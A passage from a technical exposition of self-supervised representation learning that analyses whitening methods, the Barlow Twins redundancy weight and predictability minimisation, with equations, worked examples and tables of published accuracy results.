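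A low-variance direction must still carry information that is consistent across views, because whitening amplifies differences between them. If two views of the same input differ by 0.1 along a direction that whitening scales by 7, the difference becomes 0.7. The loss therefore doesn't penalize a direction for having low variance, but it does penalize a low-variance direction that is mostly noise.

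The guarantee also depends on training reaching the target. PCA whitening omits the final rotation in the ZCA formula, and its output is just as white. In the 2022 experiments, however, its loss hardly fell and the embedding lost dimensions. The whitened output for the same images fluctuated greatly between epochs, so the target that each view was trained to match kept changing.

### Batch size and random groups

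Hard whitening requires a covariance matrix of full rank, so it needs more images than features. Because $m$ centred points span at most $m - 1$ dimensions, an embedding with $D$ features needs at least $D + 1$ images. The Barlow Twins setup, with 8,192 features and 2,048 images, could not be whitened this way.

In practice the batch size has to exceed the number of features by a wider margin, partly because small batches give noisy estimates of correlation. In *Modulate Your Spectrum in Self-Supervised Learning*, Weng, Ni and colleagues (2023) fixed the batch at 512 images and varied the number of features. Training crashed quickly with 1,024 or 2,048 features and became unstable with 512. The run with 256 features survived, but those with 64 and 128 collapsed partway through.

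Whitening features in groups of $G$ relaxes the batch-size requirement, because the batch needs only more than $G$ images. It also reduces the computation per image from being proportional to $D^2$ to being proportional to $DG$. Fixed groups would leave correlations between features in different groups, which Shuffled-DBN addresses by regrouping the features at random.

Weng and colleagues (2022) also proposed channel whitening, which makes the images in a batch orthogonal to one another instead of the features. It needs more features than images, so it suits small batches. On CIFAR-100 they divided 512 features into four groups and whitened 64 images at a time, so each group of 128 features had to make all 64 images orthogonal by itself. With two views, fixed groups did not improve accuracy (66.17%, against 66.26% with no groups), but random groups raised it to 67.51%. They found that fixed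 groups can leave the features correlated over the whole dataset even when individual batches show no problem.

With four views, the random-group version reached 92.47% on CIFAR-10 and 68.26% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it scored 69.7% after 100 epochs with a batch size of 512. W-MSE had scored 69.4% with a batch size of 4,096, but scored 66.7% in the paper's re-run with a batch size of 512.

### INTL: evening out the spectrum

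The 2023 paper shows that the transformation doesn't have to be exact whitening. Whitening multiplies the data along each eigenvector by $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Using $\lambda^{-p}$ instead turns each eigenvalue into $\lambda^{1-2p}$. For the strip above, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.02, $p = 0.5$ gives 1 and 1, while $p = 0.45$ gives 1.07 and 0.68. On CIFAR-10, values of $p$ between 0.45 and 0.55 worked about as well as exact whitening. With values of $p$ further from 0.5, the embedding collapsed.

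INTL, the method Weng and colleagues built on this, avoids computing eigenvalues, which is where the numerical trouble starts. It divides the covariance matrix by its trace (the sum of the variances), so that the eigenvalues become shares $x$ adding up to 1. A few steps of Newton's method then approximate whitening:

$$f_0 = 1, \qquad f_{k+1} = \tfrac{3}{2} f_k - \tfrac{1}{2} x f_k^3, \qquad x \to x f_T^2$$

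After INTL's four Newton steps, the strip's shares of 0.99 and 0.01 become variances of about 1.00 and 0.22. Small directions remain small, and most runs with this transformation alone failed. INTL therefore adds a trace loss, $\sum_j (1 - v_j)^2$, where $v_j$ is the variance of transformed feature $j$. The original shares must add up to 1, so a small direction can grow only if a large one shrinks, and the trace loss provably has a single minimum, where all shares are equal. The trace loss without the Newton steps also failed, with an accuracy of 16.15% on CIFAR-10.

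Equal eigenvalues mean uncorrelated features with equal variances, so at the optimum the embedding is white except for its overall scale. This condition is stronger than W-MSE's full rank and slightly weaker than the one imposed by a penalty that also fixes the variance. The version used on the benchmarks applies the same idea to images rather than features, as channel whitening does. INTL reintroduces a weight on the trace loss, but a formula sets it from the batch size, giving 0.05 for 256 images and 0.06 for 512.

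Comparisons between these methods are tricky because the original papers used different numbers of views. The 2023 paper compares them with two views each.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-MSE | 61.33% | 69.06% | 65.1% |
| Shuffled-DBN | 66.81% | 75.27% | 65.2% |
| Channel whitening, random groups | 67.78% | 76.96% | 67.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 70.90% | 80.16% | 67.7% |
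| INTL | 70.88% | 81.68% | 69.5% |

After 800 epochs on ImageNet, INTL reached 73.1%, practically the same as Barlow Twins at 73.2%.

### How much decorrelation is useful

The methods that enforce only full rank did worst in this table, which suggests that evening out the spectrum further is useful. However, the methods also differ in embedding width and batch size, which confounds the comparison. BYOL, which has no whitening step or redundancy penalty, scored 80.32% on ImageNet-100 in the same comparison, so strong decorrelation is not necessary for good accuracy.

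Extra whitening helps most when a method does little decorrelation of its own. In *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning*, Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth (2024) added a whitening layer to the end of the encoder, so that it acted on the representation, and tested it with six methods, two encoders and three datasets. BYOL gained between 1.1 and 2.8 points in the linear probe every time, while Barlow Twins never changed by more than half a point. VICReg's results ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.0, which does not fit the title's claim of consistent improvement. By far the largest gain was in a run of SwAV, a clustering method, that had collapsed to 13.84% and reached 77.74% with whitening. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) also reports a small gain from a full whitening penalty, which raised accuracy on new concepts from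 88.15% to 88.68% in a single run.

A drawback of complete whitening is that it gives every direction equal weight. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measured this on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Before whitening, the leading 95 of 768 directions carried about two-thirds of the embeddings' squared length. Afterwards, they carried 12%. A linear classifier can compensate by reweighting the directions, but a nearest-neighbour classifier cannot.

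*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) gives exact formulas for the same distinction, for $r$ white features and two equally common classes. Let $B$, between 0 and 1, measure how well a linear function of the features recovers the class. The ratio of the variance within the classes to the squared distance between their averages is $(r - B)/2B$ over all directions, but only $(1 - B)/2B$ along the line that joins the averages. With 128 features and $B = 0.9$, these ratios are about 71 and 0.06, so the classes are easy to separate along that line even though they are widely spread out in all the other directions.

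White features can be nearly useless. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes how a sufficiently flexible encoder could satisfy the whitening constraints by sending most of a batch to zero. With 100 images and two features, it could map two images to (±7.07, 0), two to (0, ±7.07) and the other 96 to (0, 0), with each image getting the same embedding in both views. Each feature would then have variance 1, the two features would be uncorrelated and the views would agree perfectly, but 96 images would be indistinguishable from each other.

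## Barlow Twins: the redundancy weight from zero to infinity

Unlike hard whitening, Barlow Twins has a weight to tune, $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero, only the invariance term remains, and when it is infinite, only the redundancy penalty does. Zbontar and colleagues tested both extremes and a small range of values near zero. For most values in between, the effect of $\lambda$ has to be calculated, and it depends on what the network is free to change.

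### The loss and the algorithm

The loss compares the features of one view with the features of the other. For image $b$ in a batch, let $z^A_{b,i}$ be feature $i$ of the first view and $z^B_{b,j}$ feature $j$ of the second, each with its batch average subtracted. The cross-correlation matrix has entries

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_b z^A_{b,i}\, z^B_{b,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z^A_{b,i})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (z^B_{b,j})^2}}$$

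and the loss is

$$L = \sum_i (C_{ii} - 1)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum, over the diagonal entries, is the invariance term. The second, over the off-diagonal entries, is the redundancy penalty. Each off-diagonal entry measures how strongly a feature in one view correlates with a different feature in the other.

1. Compute the embeddings of both views for a batch of $N$ images, which gives two matrices with $N$ rows and $d$ columns.
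2. In each matrix, subtract the average of every column and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Multiply the transpose of the first matrix by the second and divide by $N$. The result is $C$.
4. Subtract the identity matrix and square every entry.
5. Multiply the off-diagonal entries by $\lambda$, add everything up, and send the gradient back through both views.

The healthy two-feature network introduced at the start has $C$ equal to the identity, so its loss is zero. In the dimensional collapse example, every entry of $C$ is 1, so the loss is $2\lambda$. Shrinking the features does not change either loss, because step 2 undoes it.

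The best weight in the search by Zbontar and colleagues was 0.005. With $d = 8{,}192$ features, this small weight applies to 67,100,672 off-diagonal entries, while the diagonal has only 8,192. If every feature were a copy of one perfectly invariant feature, the loss would be $\lambda d(d-1)$. If instead every feature were uncorrelated with all the features in the other view, including its counterpart, the loss would be $d$. At $\lambda = 0.005$ the first loss is 41 times the second, and the two are equal only at about $\lambda = 0.00012$. *A Note on Connecting Barlow Twins with Negative-Sample-Free Contrastive Learning* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2021) suggests $\lambda = 1/d$ to balance the two groups of entries.

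### Both ends and a short sweep

Zbontar and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time. In each run, they trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and then fitted a linear probe. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the classifier's five highest-ranked predictions.

| Loss | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 71.4% | 90.2% |
| Invariance term only ($\lambda = 0$) | 57.3% | 80.5% |
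| Redundancy penalty only | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Both terms, no batch normalisation inside the projector | 71.2% | 89.7% |
| The same, with covariances in place of correlations | 53.4% | 76.7% |

With the penalty alone, the top-5 score is at chance too. With the invariance term alone, the network loses 14 points but still learns a good deal. Both 8,192 copies of one feature and 8,192 different invariant features would satisfy that term, and the features start out different from one another because the weights are randomly initialised.

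The last row shows how much the standardisation in step 2 matters. Covariance depends on scale, so a feature with a cross-view correlation of 0.25 can still have a diagonal entry of 1 if its variance is 4. The loss then no longer measures agreement, which is a plausible reason for the 18-point drop, although Zbontar and colleagues don't explain it.

They also varied the weight with both terms in place, testing 0.002, 0.005, 0.007, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, and concluded that the method is not very sensitive to it. That is fair for this tenfold range, but the largest weight is only four times the best one, which is far from a run with no invariance term. On other data, raising the weight did cause problems. Accuracy tended to fall from 0.05 upwards on graphs in *Barlow Graph Auto-Encoder for Unsupervised Network Embedding* (2021), and training became unstable above 0.01 on colon tissue in *Efficient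 Self-Supervised Barlow Twins from Limited Tissue Slide Cohorts* (2024). Zollikofer and colleagues also lost accuracy when the weight was too large.

### Why noise satisfies the penalty

The penalty is zero when all the off-diagonal entries of $C$ are zero. Useful features can achieve this by each encoding a different fact about the image, but so can features in one view that are unrelated to those in the other. In that case the diagonal entries are also zero, but without the invariance term the loss doesn't depend on the diagonal. For example, a feature could depend only on whether the program had blurred that particular view, or it could change sign at the slightest change in the pixels.

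Tsai and colleagues make the same point more generally. They show that the sum of the squared entries of $C$ estimates the linear version of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence that in this version detects only linear relations. Contrastive learning increases the dependence between two views of an image. The redundancy penalty reduces every term of this sum except the diagonal ones, which make up one in 8,192 of the terms. Without an invariance term to keep the diagonal entries large, the easiest way to lower the rest may be to make the views unrelated.

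(Their reading of the method led Tsai and colleagues to a modified loss that pushes the off-diagonal entries towards −1 instead of 0. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet it performed about the same as the original. This is less odd than it looks, because many features can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. For 128 features the average correlation can't go below −1/127, so in practice both targets ask for values near zero.)

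Zbontar and colleagues say that computing the redundancy penalty from correlations within a single view instead gave similar performance in preliminary analyses. But the two versions treat noise differently. The table gives the size of each term for $d$ features, before multiplying by $\lambda$ and ignoring sampling error.

| Embedding | Invariance term | Cross-view penalty | Own-view penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
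| Different features that agree across views | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of one feature that agrees across views | 0 | $d(d-1)$ | $d(d-1)$ |
| White noise, unrelated between views | $d$ | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of one noise value, unrelated between views | $d$ | 0 | $d(d-1)$ |

White noise satisfies both the cross-view and within-view penalties, while a single noise value copied into every feature satisfies only the cross-view one. Barlow Twins uses only the cross-view penalty, so a run with no invariance term could end with an effective rank anywhere between 1 and $d$, and a high rank would not show that the model had learned anything.

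The earlier four-image example of loss of invariance is a partial exception. It satisfies the own-view penalty, but feature 1 in its first view equals feature 2 in its second, so one cross-view entry is 1. This is an artifact of the small batch, because two features in two views give four variables, and at most three variables can be mutually uncorrelated across four images.

This explains how a network trained with only the penalty can reach zero loss without learning anything about images, but it doesn't prove that this happened in the 0.1% run. A nearly constant embedding would also satisfy the penalty, since step 2 would magnify its remaining numerical noise to variance 1, and that noise would be unrelated between views. Moreover, the probe is applied to the representation, not the embedding. Hua and colleagues' fully collapsed network still scored well above chance when its representation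 was probed, and an encoder that recorded only the average colour of each crop should beat 0.1%. A score of exactly chance therefore suggests that something worse happened to the encoder, such as a constant output or a numerical failure. Zbontar and colleagues reported only the two accuracies for this run, so the cause is unknown.

### A model with noisy features

If a network can make $C$ equal to the identity, it can bring both terms of the loss to zero, and the weight does not affect the minimum. A large weight can do harm at the minimum only when some correlation between the features is unavoidable, so that the two terms conflict. The following model illustrates that conflict, but nobody has fitted it to a trained network.

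Let each of the $d$ features have variance 1 and consist of two parts:

$$z_i = \sqrt{c}\; s_i + \sqrt{1-c}\; n_i$$

The signal $s_i$ is the same in both views of an image, while the noise $n_i$ is drawn independently for each view and each feature. The signals of any two features have correlation $r$, which the network cannot lower. The network can adjust only $c$, the share of each feature's variance that is signal.

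Only the signal survives from one view to the other, so the diagonal entries of $C$ are $c$ and the off-diagonal entries are $cr$. The loss becomes

$$L = d(1-c)^2 + \lambda c^2 d(d-1) r^2$$

Raising $c$ improves agreement, but it also exposes more of the correlation between the signals. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1 - c = \lambda c (d-1) r^2$, and so

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda (d-1) r^2}$$

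For $d = 8{,}192$ and $r = 0.02$:

| Redundancy weight $\lambda$ | Cross-view correlation $c$ |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.03 |

If a feature has a correlation of 0.02 with each of the 8,191 others, its squared correlations sum to $(d-1)r^2 = 3.28$. When $d$ signals span only $k$ dimensions, their average squared correlation is at least $(d/k - 1)/(d-1)$, so 8,192 signals in 1,916 dimensions have a root-mean-square correlation of at least 0.02. The encoder outputs 2,048 features, which is close to 1,916 and makes 0.02 a reasonable value, although a nonlinear projector can spread the features over more dimensions.

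The model predicts a gradual loss of invariance, with no threshold at which the features suddenly fail, and $c$ reaches zero only in the limit. It also predicts very little change between weights of 0.002 and 0.02, which matches the flat sweep. This match is weak support for the model, since any account that places the damage at larger weights would predict the same thing.

Zhang (2025), in *On the Optimal Representation Efficiency of Barlow Twins*, similarly models augmentation as independent Gaussian noise added to the embedding. For a feature with variance $v$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, Zhang gives the cross-view correlation as $v/(v + \sigma^2)$, which is 0.8 when $\sigma^2$ is a quarter of $v$. This formula holds when both views carry noise, but Zhang adds noise to only one, which would give the square root. The paper proves that Barlow Twins uses all its dimensions equally when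 $C$ is the identity. Because $\lambda$ has no effect at that point, the proof does not cover what happens when the weight is too large.

Accuracy need not follow $c$ closely, because $c$ describes the embedding, while the probe is applied to the representation. A linear classifier can also average over many noisy features that carry related signals, so accuracy could stay high for some time after individual features have become unreliable.

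### If the network can rearrange its signals

The model's most important assumption is that $r$ is fixed and every feature has the same $c$. A real network could instead give up agreement between views on some features to keep it on others. With signals in 1,916 dimensions, it could give 1,916 features one uncorrelated signal each, with perfect agreement between views, and fill the remaining 6,276 with noise. The penalty would then be zero and the invariance term 6,276 for any $\lambda$.

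Spreading the damage evenly, as in the model above, gives a loss of about 3,690 at $\lambda = 0.25$, which is clearly better than sacrificing features. The two arrangements tie at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 10$ the even arrangement has a loss of about 7,950, and sacrificing features is better. For any weight of 1 or more, 6,276 is the lowest loss possible with signals in 1,916 dimensions.

Under the fixed-$r$ model, invariance fades everywhere as the weight grows. But if the network can rearrange its signals, the best solution at $\lambda = 10$ or $\lambda = 10{,}000$ still contains 1,916 perfectly invariant features, because the invariance term, however small its relative weight, gives useful features a lower loss than noise. The loss stops distinguishing them only when the invariance term is removed entirely. The 0.1% result is therefore poor evidence about large but finite weights.

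Training might not find such a solution, however. When the penalty supplies nearly all of the gradient, the network may settle into noise first and recover slowly, if at all. A large weight also makes the gradient larger. LARS, the optimiser in the original experiments, removes most of this effect by scaling each layer's update to the size of that layer's weights, but Zbontar and colleagues excluded the biases and batch-normalisation parameters from that scaling.

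The tie at $\lambda = 1$ is a special point of the loss, and Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, built a solvable theory on it. They used a linear network $z = Wx$, set $\lambda$ to 1 and dropped the standardisation, so that the loss became

$$L = \|W \Gamma W^\top - I\|^2$$

where $\Gamma$ is the average product of the inputs from the two views. Rotating the embedding leaves this loss unchanged, which is not true of Barlow Twins at other weights. If $W$ has singular value $s_j$ along an eigenvector of $\Gamma$ with eigenvalue $\gamma_j$, that direction contributes $(1 - \gamma_j s_j^2)^2$. For $\gamma_j = 0.25$ the contribution vanishes at $s_j = 2$. As long as $\Gamma$ has at least $d$ positive eigenvalues, the network can reach zero loss with a weight of 1.

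This doesn't contradict the noisy-feature model, which has $c = 0.23$ at the same weight. The linear network can remove the correlation between its signals, so $r$ is zero. And without standardisation, a larger scale can make up for weak agreement between the views along a direction.

Their theory also implies that measuring rank too early can be misleading. From small initial weights, the network learns one direction at a time, and the waiting time for each is roughly proportional to $1/\gamma_j$. If the squared singular values start at one millionth, a direction with $\gamma_j = 1$ appears after 1.7 units of training time and one with $\gamma_j = 0.1$ after 20. An embedding measured between those times looks dimensionally collapsed, although the second direction would appear with more training.

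Simon and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on STL-10 with a redundancy weight of $\lambda = 1$ and 512 embedding features. They did not standardise the features before the loss, and they used smaller initial network weights and a lower learning rate. The network trained more slowly than a standard run with $\lambda = 0.0051$, but its final linear-probe accuracy was only a few percent lower. Because they changed several settings together, the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the redundancy weight alone. The result does show that a weight about 200 times the usual one need not ruin the representation. The noisy-feature model would also predict moderate damage here, with $c = 0.83$ for 512 features and $r = 0.02$, although it assumes the standardisation that this run left out.

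### The information-bottleneck reading

Zbontar and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for having a weight at all. The information bottleneck is a principle for choosing what a representation should keep and what it should discard. In their version, the embedding $Z$ should be informative about the original image $X$ and uninformative about the particular alterations that produced the view $Y$. They express this as minimising

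$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance. Their derivation gets from here to the Barlow Twins loss in five steps.

1. Write each mutual information as a difference of entropies, $I(Z;Y) = H(Z) - H(Z|Y)$ and likewise for $X$. The network is deterministic, so the view fixes the embedding and $H(Z|Y) = 0$.
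2. Collect terms and divide by $\beta$, which leaves $H(Z|X) - \frac{\beta - 1}{\beta} H(Z)$.
3. Discard $\beta \leq 1$, for which a constant embedding is best. For larger $\beta$, rename the positive number $(\beta-1)/\beta$ as $\lambda$.
4. Assume that $Z$ is Gaussian. Its entropy then depends only on the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, and the objective becomes the average of $\log|\Sigma_{Z|X}|$ minus $\lambda \log|\Sigma_Z|$.
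5. Replace both terms. The invariance term stands in for $\log|\Sigma_{Z|X}|$, the spread of the embeddings of one image's views, and the squared off-diagonal correlations stand in for $-\log|\Sigma_Z|$.

Step 5 accounts for most of the gap. Zbontar and colleagues made the replacement because optimising the determinants directly gave worse results. They justify it by noting that decorrelating the features also maximises the determinant when every variance is fixed at 1. That argument applies to the correlation matrix within one view, whose diagonal is always 1. The method uses the cross-view correlation matrix, whose diagonal measures agreement between views and can fall below 1.

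Other researchers have found further gaps. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Potential of Probabilistic Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that the derivation does not directly address the fact that there are two views. Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, object to the treatment of deterministic networks, for which the mutual information between input and output is generally infinite when the values are continuous. They place the randomness in the data instead. They also note that an entropy computed from averages and covariances alone is an upper bound. A feature that takes only the values 1 and −1 equally often has the same variance as a standard Gaussian feature, but it can convey at most one bit. Raising the bound does not guarantee more information.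 (Tsai and colleagues' reading in terms of dependence needs no Gaussian assumption, which they count in its favour.)

Janiak and colleagues tried to model the randomness by making the network output a distribution and sampling from it, with an extra loss term that limits how much information the samples can carry. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, ordinary Barlow Twins scored 49.5%. Sampling the embedding barely changed this (48.9%), but sampling the representation lowered it to 45.1%. They trained each version once. Their explanation is that a bottleneck on the representation favours what the views share at the expense of information that later tasks need.

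Within the range of weights it covers, the derivation does not predict that a large weight does harm. Since $\lambda = (\beta - 1)/\beta$, the weight is always below 1 (0.5 for $\beta = 2$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 100$). In the limit of infinite $\beta$, the objective becomes $H(Z|X) - H(Z) = -I(Z;X)$, so the network should keep as much information about the image as possible. Noise unrelated to the image has $I(Z;X) = 0$, the worst possible value.

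The noisy-feature model gives the same result for intermediate weights. The noise contributes $\log|\Sigma_{Z|X}| = d\log(1-c)$, which falls without limit as the agreement approaches 1. The determinant of the full covariance matrix can't be smaller than that of the noise alone, so the whole objective is at most $(1-\lambda)\,d\log(1-c)$. For any $\lambda$ below 1, this bound also falls without limit, so perfect agreement always minimizes the objective. With squared correlations in place of the determinants, the same features at $\lambda = 0.25$ settle at an agreement of 0.55.

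So the harm below a weight of 1 comes from the replacement in step 5, not from the bottleneck principle. Each replacement may have the same optimum as the term it replaces, but when the two terms conflict, the compromise between them depends on the shapes of the replacements. The derivation does not cover weights above 1. If the objective is extended to them, it rewards entropy more than it penalises the spread between views of one image. At an infinite weight, white noise is as good as any other embedding with the same covariance.

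## Predictability minimisation: an experiment that pushed the weight too far

Zbontar and colleagues ended their sweep at four times the best redundancy weight, before anything went wrong. Zollikofer and colleagues kept the invariance term and raised the weight until accuracy fell. In December 2024 they reported that a large redundancy weight leads to "model collapse", both in Barlow Twins and in their own method, SSLPM (self-supervised learning with predictability minimisation). However, their loss curves suggest something rather different from a collapse of the features.

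### Three measures of redundancy

Correlation compares features two at a time, so it can miss a feature that repeats a combination of many others. Zollikofer and colleagues use three measures of redundancy, all for features with average 0 and variance 1:

- Average absolute covariance is the mean size of the covariance, ignoring its sign, over all pairs of different features.
- Linear redundancy is the share of a feature's variance that a linear regression on all the other features can explain, averaged over the features.
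- Non-linear redundancy is the same share with a small neural network in place of the regression.

If $x_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $x_j$, linear redundancy is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \min_b\, \mathbb{E}\big[(x_{-j}\cdot b - x_j)^2\big]\Big)$$

All three measures lie between 0 and 1. The average absolute covariance is at most the square root of linear redundancy, and it can be much smaller. For example, if we add a feature equal to the sum of 100 independent features divided by 10, its covariance with each of them is 0.1, and every other covariance is zero. The average over all 5,050 pairs is 100 × 0.1 / 5,050, or about 0.002. But linear redundancy is 1, because any 100 of the 101 features determine the remaining one exactly.

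Although these 101 features have a linear redundancy of 1, they still span 100 dimensions and have an effective rank of 99.9, so this is not dimensional collapse.

Linear redundancy has a blind spot too. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, gave the example of a unit that is the exclusive-or of two others, which no linear predictor can detect. With values of 1 and −1, exclusive-or amounts to multiplication (up to a sign):

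| Image | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C = A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Every pair of features has zero covariance, so both the average absolute covariance and linear redundancy are 0. But any two features determine the third, so non-linear redundancy is 1.

Zollikofer and colleagues use a different example in the proof of their Corollary 3.5, which shows that zero linear redundancy does not imply zero non-linear redundancy. They take two independent Gaussian features $X$ and $Y$ and add $Z = (X^2 - Y^2)/2$. They give the non-linear redundancy as 1, but the correct value is 1/3, which is still enough for the proof. $X$ and $Z$ determine $Y^2$ but not the sign of $Y$, so the best prediction of $Y$ is always zero. The same is true of $X$, so only $Z$ is predictable.

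They measured all this on the 512 outputs of a ResNet-18 encoder. Because they swap the terms "embedding" and "representation", what they call "embedding space redundancy" is redundancy in the representation. For the two predictability measures, they picked a fifth of the features at random, fitted the predictors on 80% of the data and scored them on the rest. They trained the neural network for a fixed number of steps, so the non-linear measure can miss dependence that a better-trained network would find.

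### A game between encoder and predictor

SSLPM goes back to Schmidhuber's method, which gives each feature its own predictor. Training adjusts each predictor to predict its feature from all the others, and adjusts the feature to make that prediction fail. The goal was the factorial code that Barlow had described.

Schmidhuber warned in the 1992 paper that when a loss combines several opposing terms, there may be no code that satisfies all of them at once, so someone has to tune their relative weights. His preferred version of the method avoided this tuning by having the features maximise the same error that the predictors minimise. He also noted that if a code has more units than it needs, the surplus units can satisfy the independence requirement by becoming constant. SSLPM rules out this harmless solution because it standardises every feature to variance 1. A surplus feature therefore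 has to vary, and one way to do so without being predictable from the other features is to encode noise.

SSLPM works as follows.

1. Pass two views of each image through the encoder and projector, and standardise each feature over the batch.
2. Stack the embeddings of both views, so that a batch of $b$ images gives $2b$ rows.
3. Hide each entry with probability one half, by setting it to zero.
4. Fit a single predictor that fills in the hidden entries of a row from the visible entries of the same row.
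5. Update the encoder and projector to lower

$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 - \lambda P$$

Here $P$ is the predictor's average squared error on the hidden entries, and the first term is the invariance term from Barlow Twins. The minus sign makes training adversarial, because the predictor is updated to lower $P$ and the encoder to raise it. A predictor that always outputs zero has an error of about 1, because every feature has variance 1. So $P$ is near 0 when the visible features determine the hidden ones and near 1 when they don't help predict them.

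SSLPM's predictor works within one view at a time, so its penalty is an own-view penalty. White noise that is unrelated between views gives $P \approx 1$, the best possible value, and only the invariance term penalises it.

Zollikofer and colleagues built two kinds of predictor. The ridge-regression version uses a formula to compute the best linear predictor for each batch. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the solution stable. The neural-network version trains its predictor by gradient descent for up to 500 steps between encoder updates, and the predictor can have one layer, which makes it linear, or several. To make this version train stably, they had to double the batch size to 512 images, cap $P$ at 1 and use its logarithm in the encoder's loss.

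They trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs on the two CIFAR sets and 400 on ImageNet-100. These are average accuracies over repeated runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 92.21% | 70.94% | 80.31% |
| SSLPM, ridge regression | 92.70% | 70.46% | 79.17% |
| SSLPM, one-layer predictor | 90.39% | 67.74% | 76.19% |
| SSLPM, three-layer predictor | 86.69% | 47.65% | 64.27% |
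| Invariance term only ($\lambda = 0$) | 77.71% | 34.05% | 50.81% |

The accuracies come from a linear classifier that trained alongside the encoder without influencing it. On ImageNet-100, Zollikofer and colleagues also ran the usual linear probe on the frozen encoder, and they describe the differences as within the margin of error. That is fair for most methods, but accuracy rose from 50.81% to 57.78% for the model with zero weight and from 64.27% to 67.93% for the one with a three-layer predictor. The table therefore somewhat understates the quality of the two weakest representations.

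The three-layer result may reflect a training problem, although Zollikofer and colleagues lean towards concluding that removing non-linear redundancy does harm. On CIFAR-10, the predictors with two or more layers removed less redundancy than the one-layer predictor, so they may have been poor opponents for the encoder. The one-layer version is better evidence of harm, because it left less redundancy than ridge regression on all three measures and still scored 2.3 points lower on CIFAR-10. However, it also differed from ridge regression in batch size and in the form of its loss.

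### Raising the weight

Zollikofer and colleagues varied the weight of SSLPM's penalty on CIFAR-10. A weight of 0.01 had little effect. Above 0.25, accuracy fell sharply while the predictor's error kept rising, and the error was close to 1 at weights of 1 and 2. Higher predictor error indicates less redundancy under this method, so the runs with the worst accuracy scored among the best on redundancy.

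For comparison, a ridge-regression run that scored 92.81% finished with an error of 0.65, so in a good model the visible half of the features still accounted for about a third of the variance in the hidden half.

The invariance loss nearly vanished at first, then grew again as the predictor's error rose, especially at large weights, while the total loss fell steadily. A likely reason is that features agree most easily when many of them copy a few simple signals, and copies are easy to predict. To become unpredictable, the features need extra variation. Once little unused information shared by both views remains, that variation has to come from details specific to one view, which raises the invariance loss.

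A small calculation shows how the trade works, and also turns up a puzzle about the size of the weight. Suppose a large number of features all carry one shared signal, which makes up a share $c$ of each feature's variance, and that the rest is independent noise. The visible features reveal the signal almost exactly, so the predictor's error is about $1 - c$. The cross-view correlation is $c$, so each feature adds $(1-c)^2$ to the invariance loss. If the loss averages this over the features, it becomes

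$$L = (1-c)^2 - \lambda(1-c)$$

which is lowest at $c = 1 - \lambda/2$. The correlation between views is then 0.88 at a weight of 0.25, 0.5 at a weight of 1 and zero at a weight of 2. (A real encoder can also find new signals, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

But the published formula sums the invariance loss over the features instead of averaging it. The largest possible reward for unpredictability is $\lambda$, so with 512 features and a weight of 2, the best solution could lose at most about 0.06 of correlation per feature on average. That is hard to reconcile with a sharp drop above 0.25. Perhaps the code averages the loss, or perhaps training ended far from the best solution.

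The weights in SSLPM and Barlow Twins are on different scales. In Barlow Twins, $\lambda$ multiplies a sum of millions of squared correlations, whereas in SSLPM it multiplies a single average between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.25 in SSLPM is therefore not 50 times stronger than 0.005 in Barlow Twins. The neural-network version has yet another scale because it uses a logarithm.

### Was it collapse?

The results at large weights do not fit Zollikofer and colleagues' definition of collapse, which is complete collapse, because the invariance loss rose. The standardisation also makes it impossible to lower the loss by shrinking everything to a constant.

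Dimensional collapse of the embedding does not fit either, because $P$ was near 1. If the features were copies of one another, or lay in a small subspace, the visible half would predict the hidden half well and $P$ would be near 0.

The remaining explanation is loss of invariance. It matches both curves, since the features are hard to predict from one another and agree less and less between views. It is also the failure we would expect from the noisy-feature model of Barlow Twins. I rely mostly on the rising invariance loss here because it measures agreement directly, whereas accuracy could have fallen for many reasons.

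The sweep leaves gaps in the diagnosis because it shows accuracy and losses but not the rank of the features or their spread before standardisation. The same two curves would appear if the embedding had shrunk to almost nothing and standardisation were magnifying numerical noise. The curves also cover only SSLPM. An overweighted Barlow Twins could lose dimensions as well as invariance, because its cross-view penalty tolerates many copies of one noise value, which an own-view predictor would detect at once.

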